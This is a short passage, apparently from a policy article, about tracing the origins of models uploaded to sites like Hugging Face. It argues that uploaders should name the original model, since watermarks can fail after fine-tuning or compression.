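Comparing an uploaded model with its original is easiest when the uploader names the original. Tracing undeclared origins across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, according to Casper and colleagues, and common changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make watermarks undetectable. Requiring uploaders to name the original would add very little work for honest users. The platform would still not detect steering that a company applies on its own servers, so the company would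 have to test for that.
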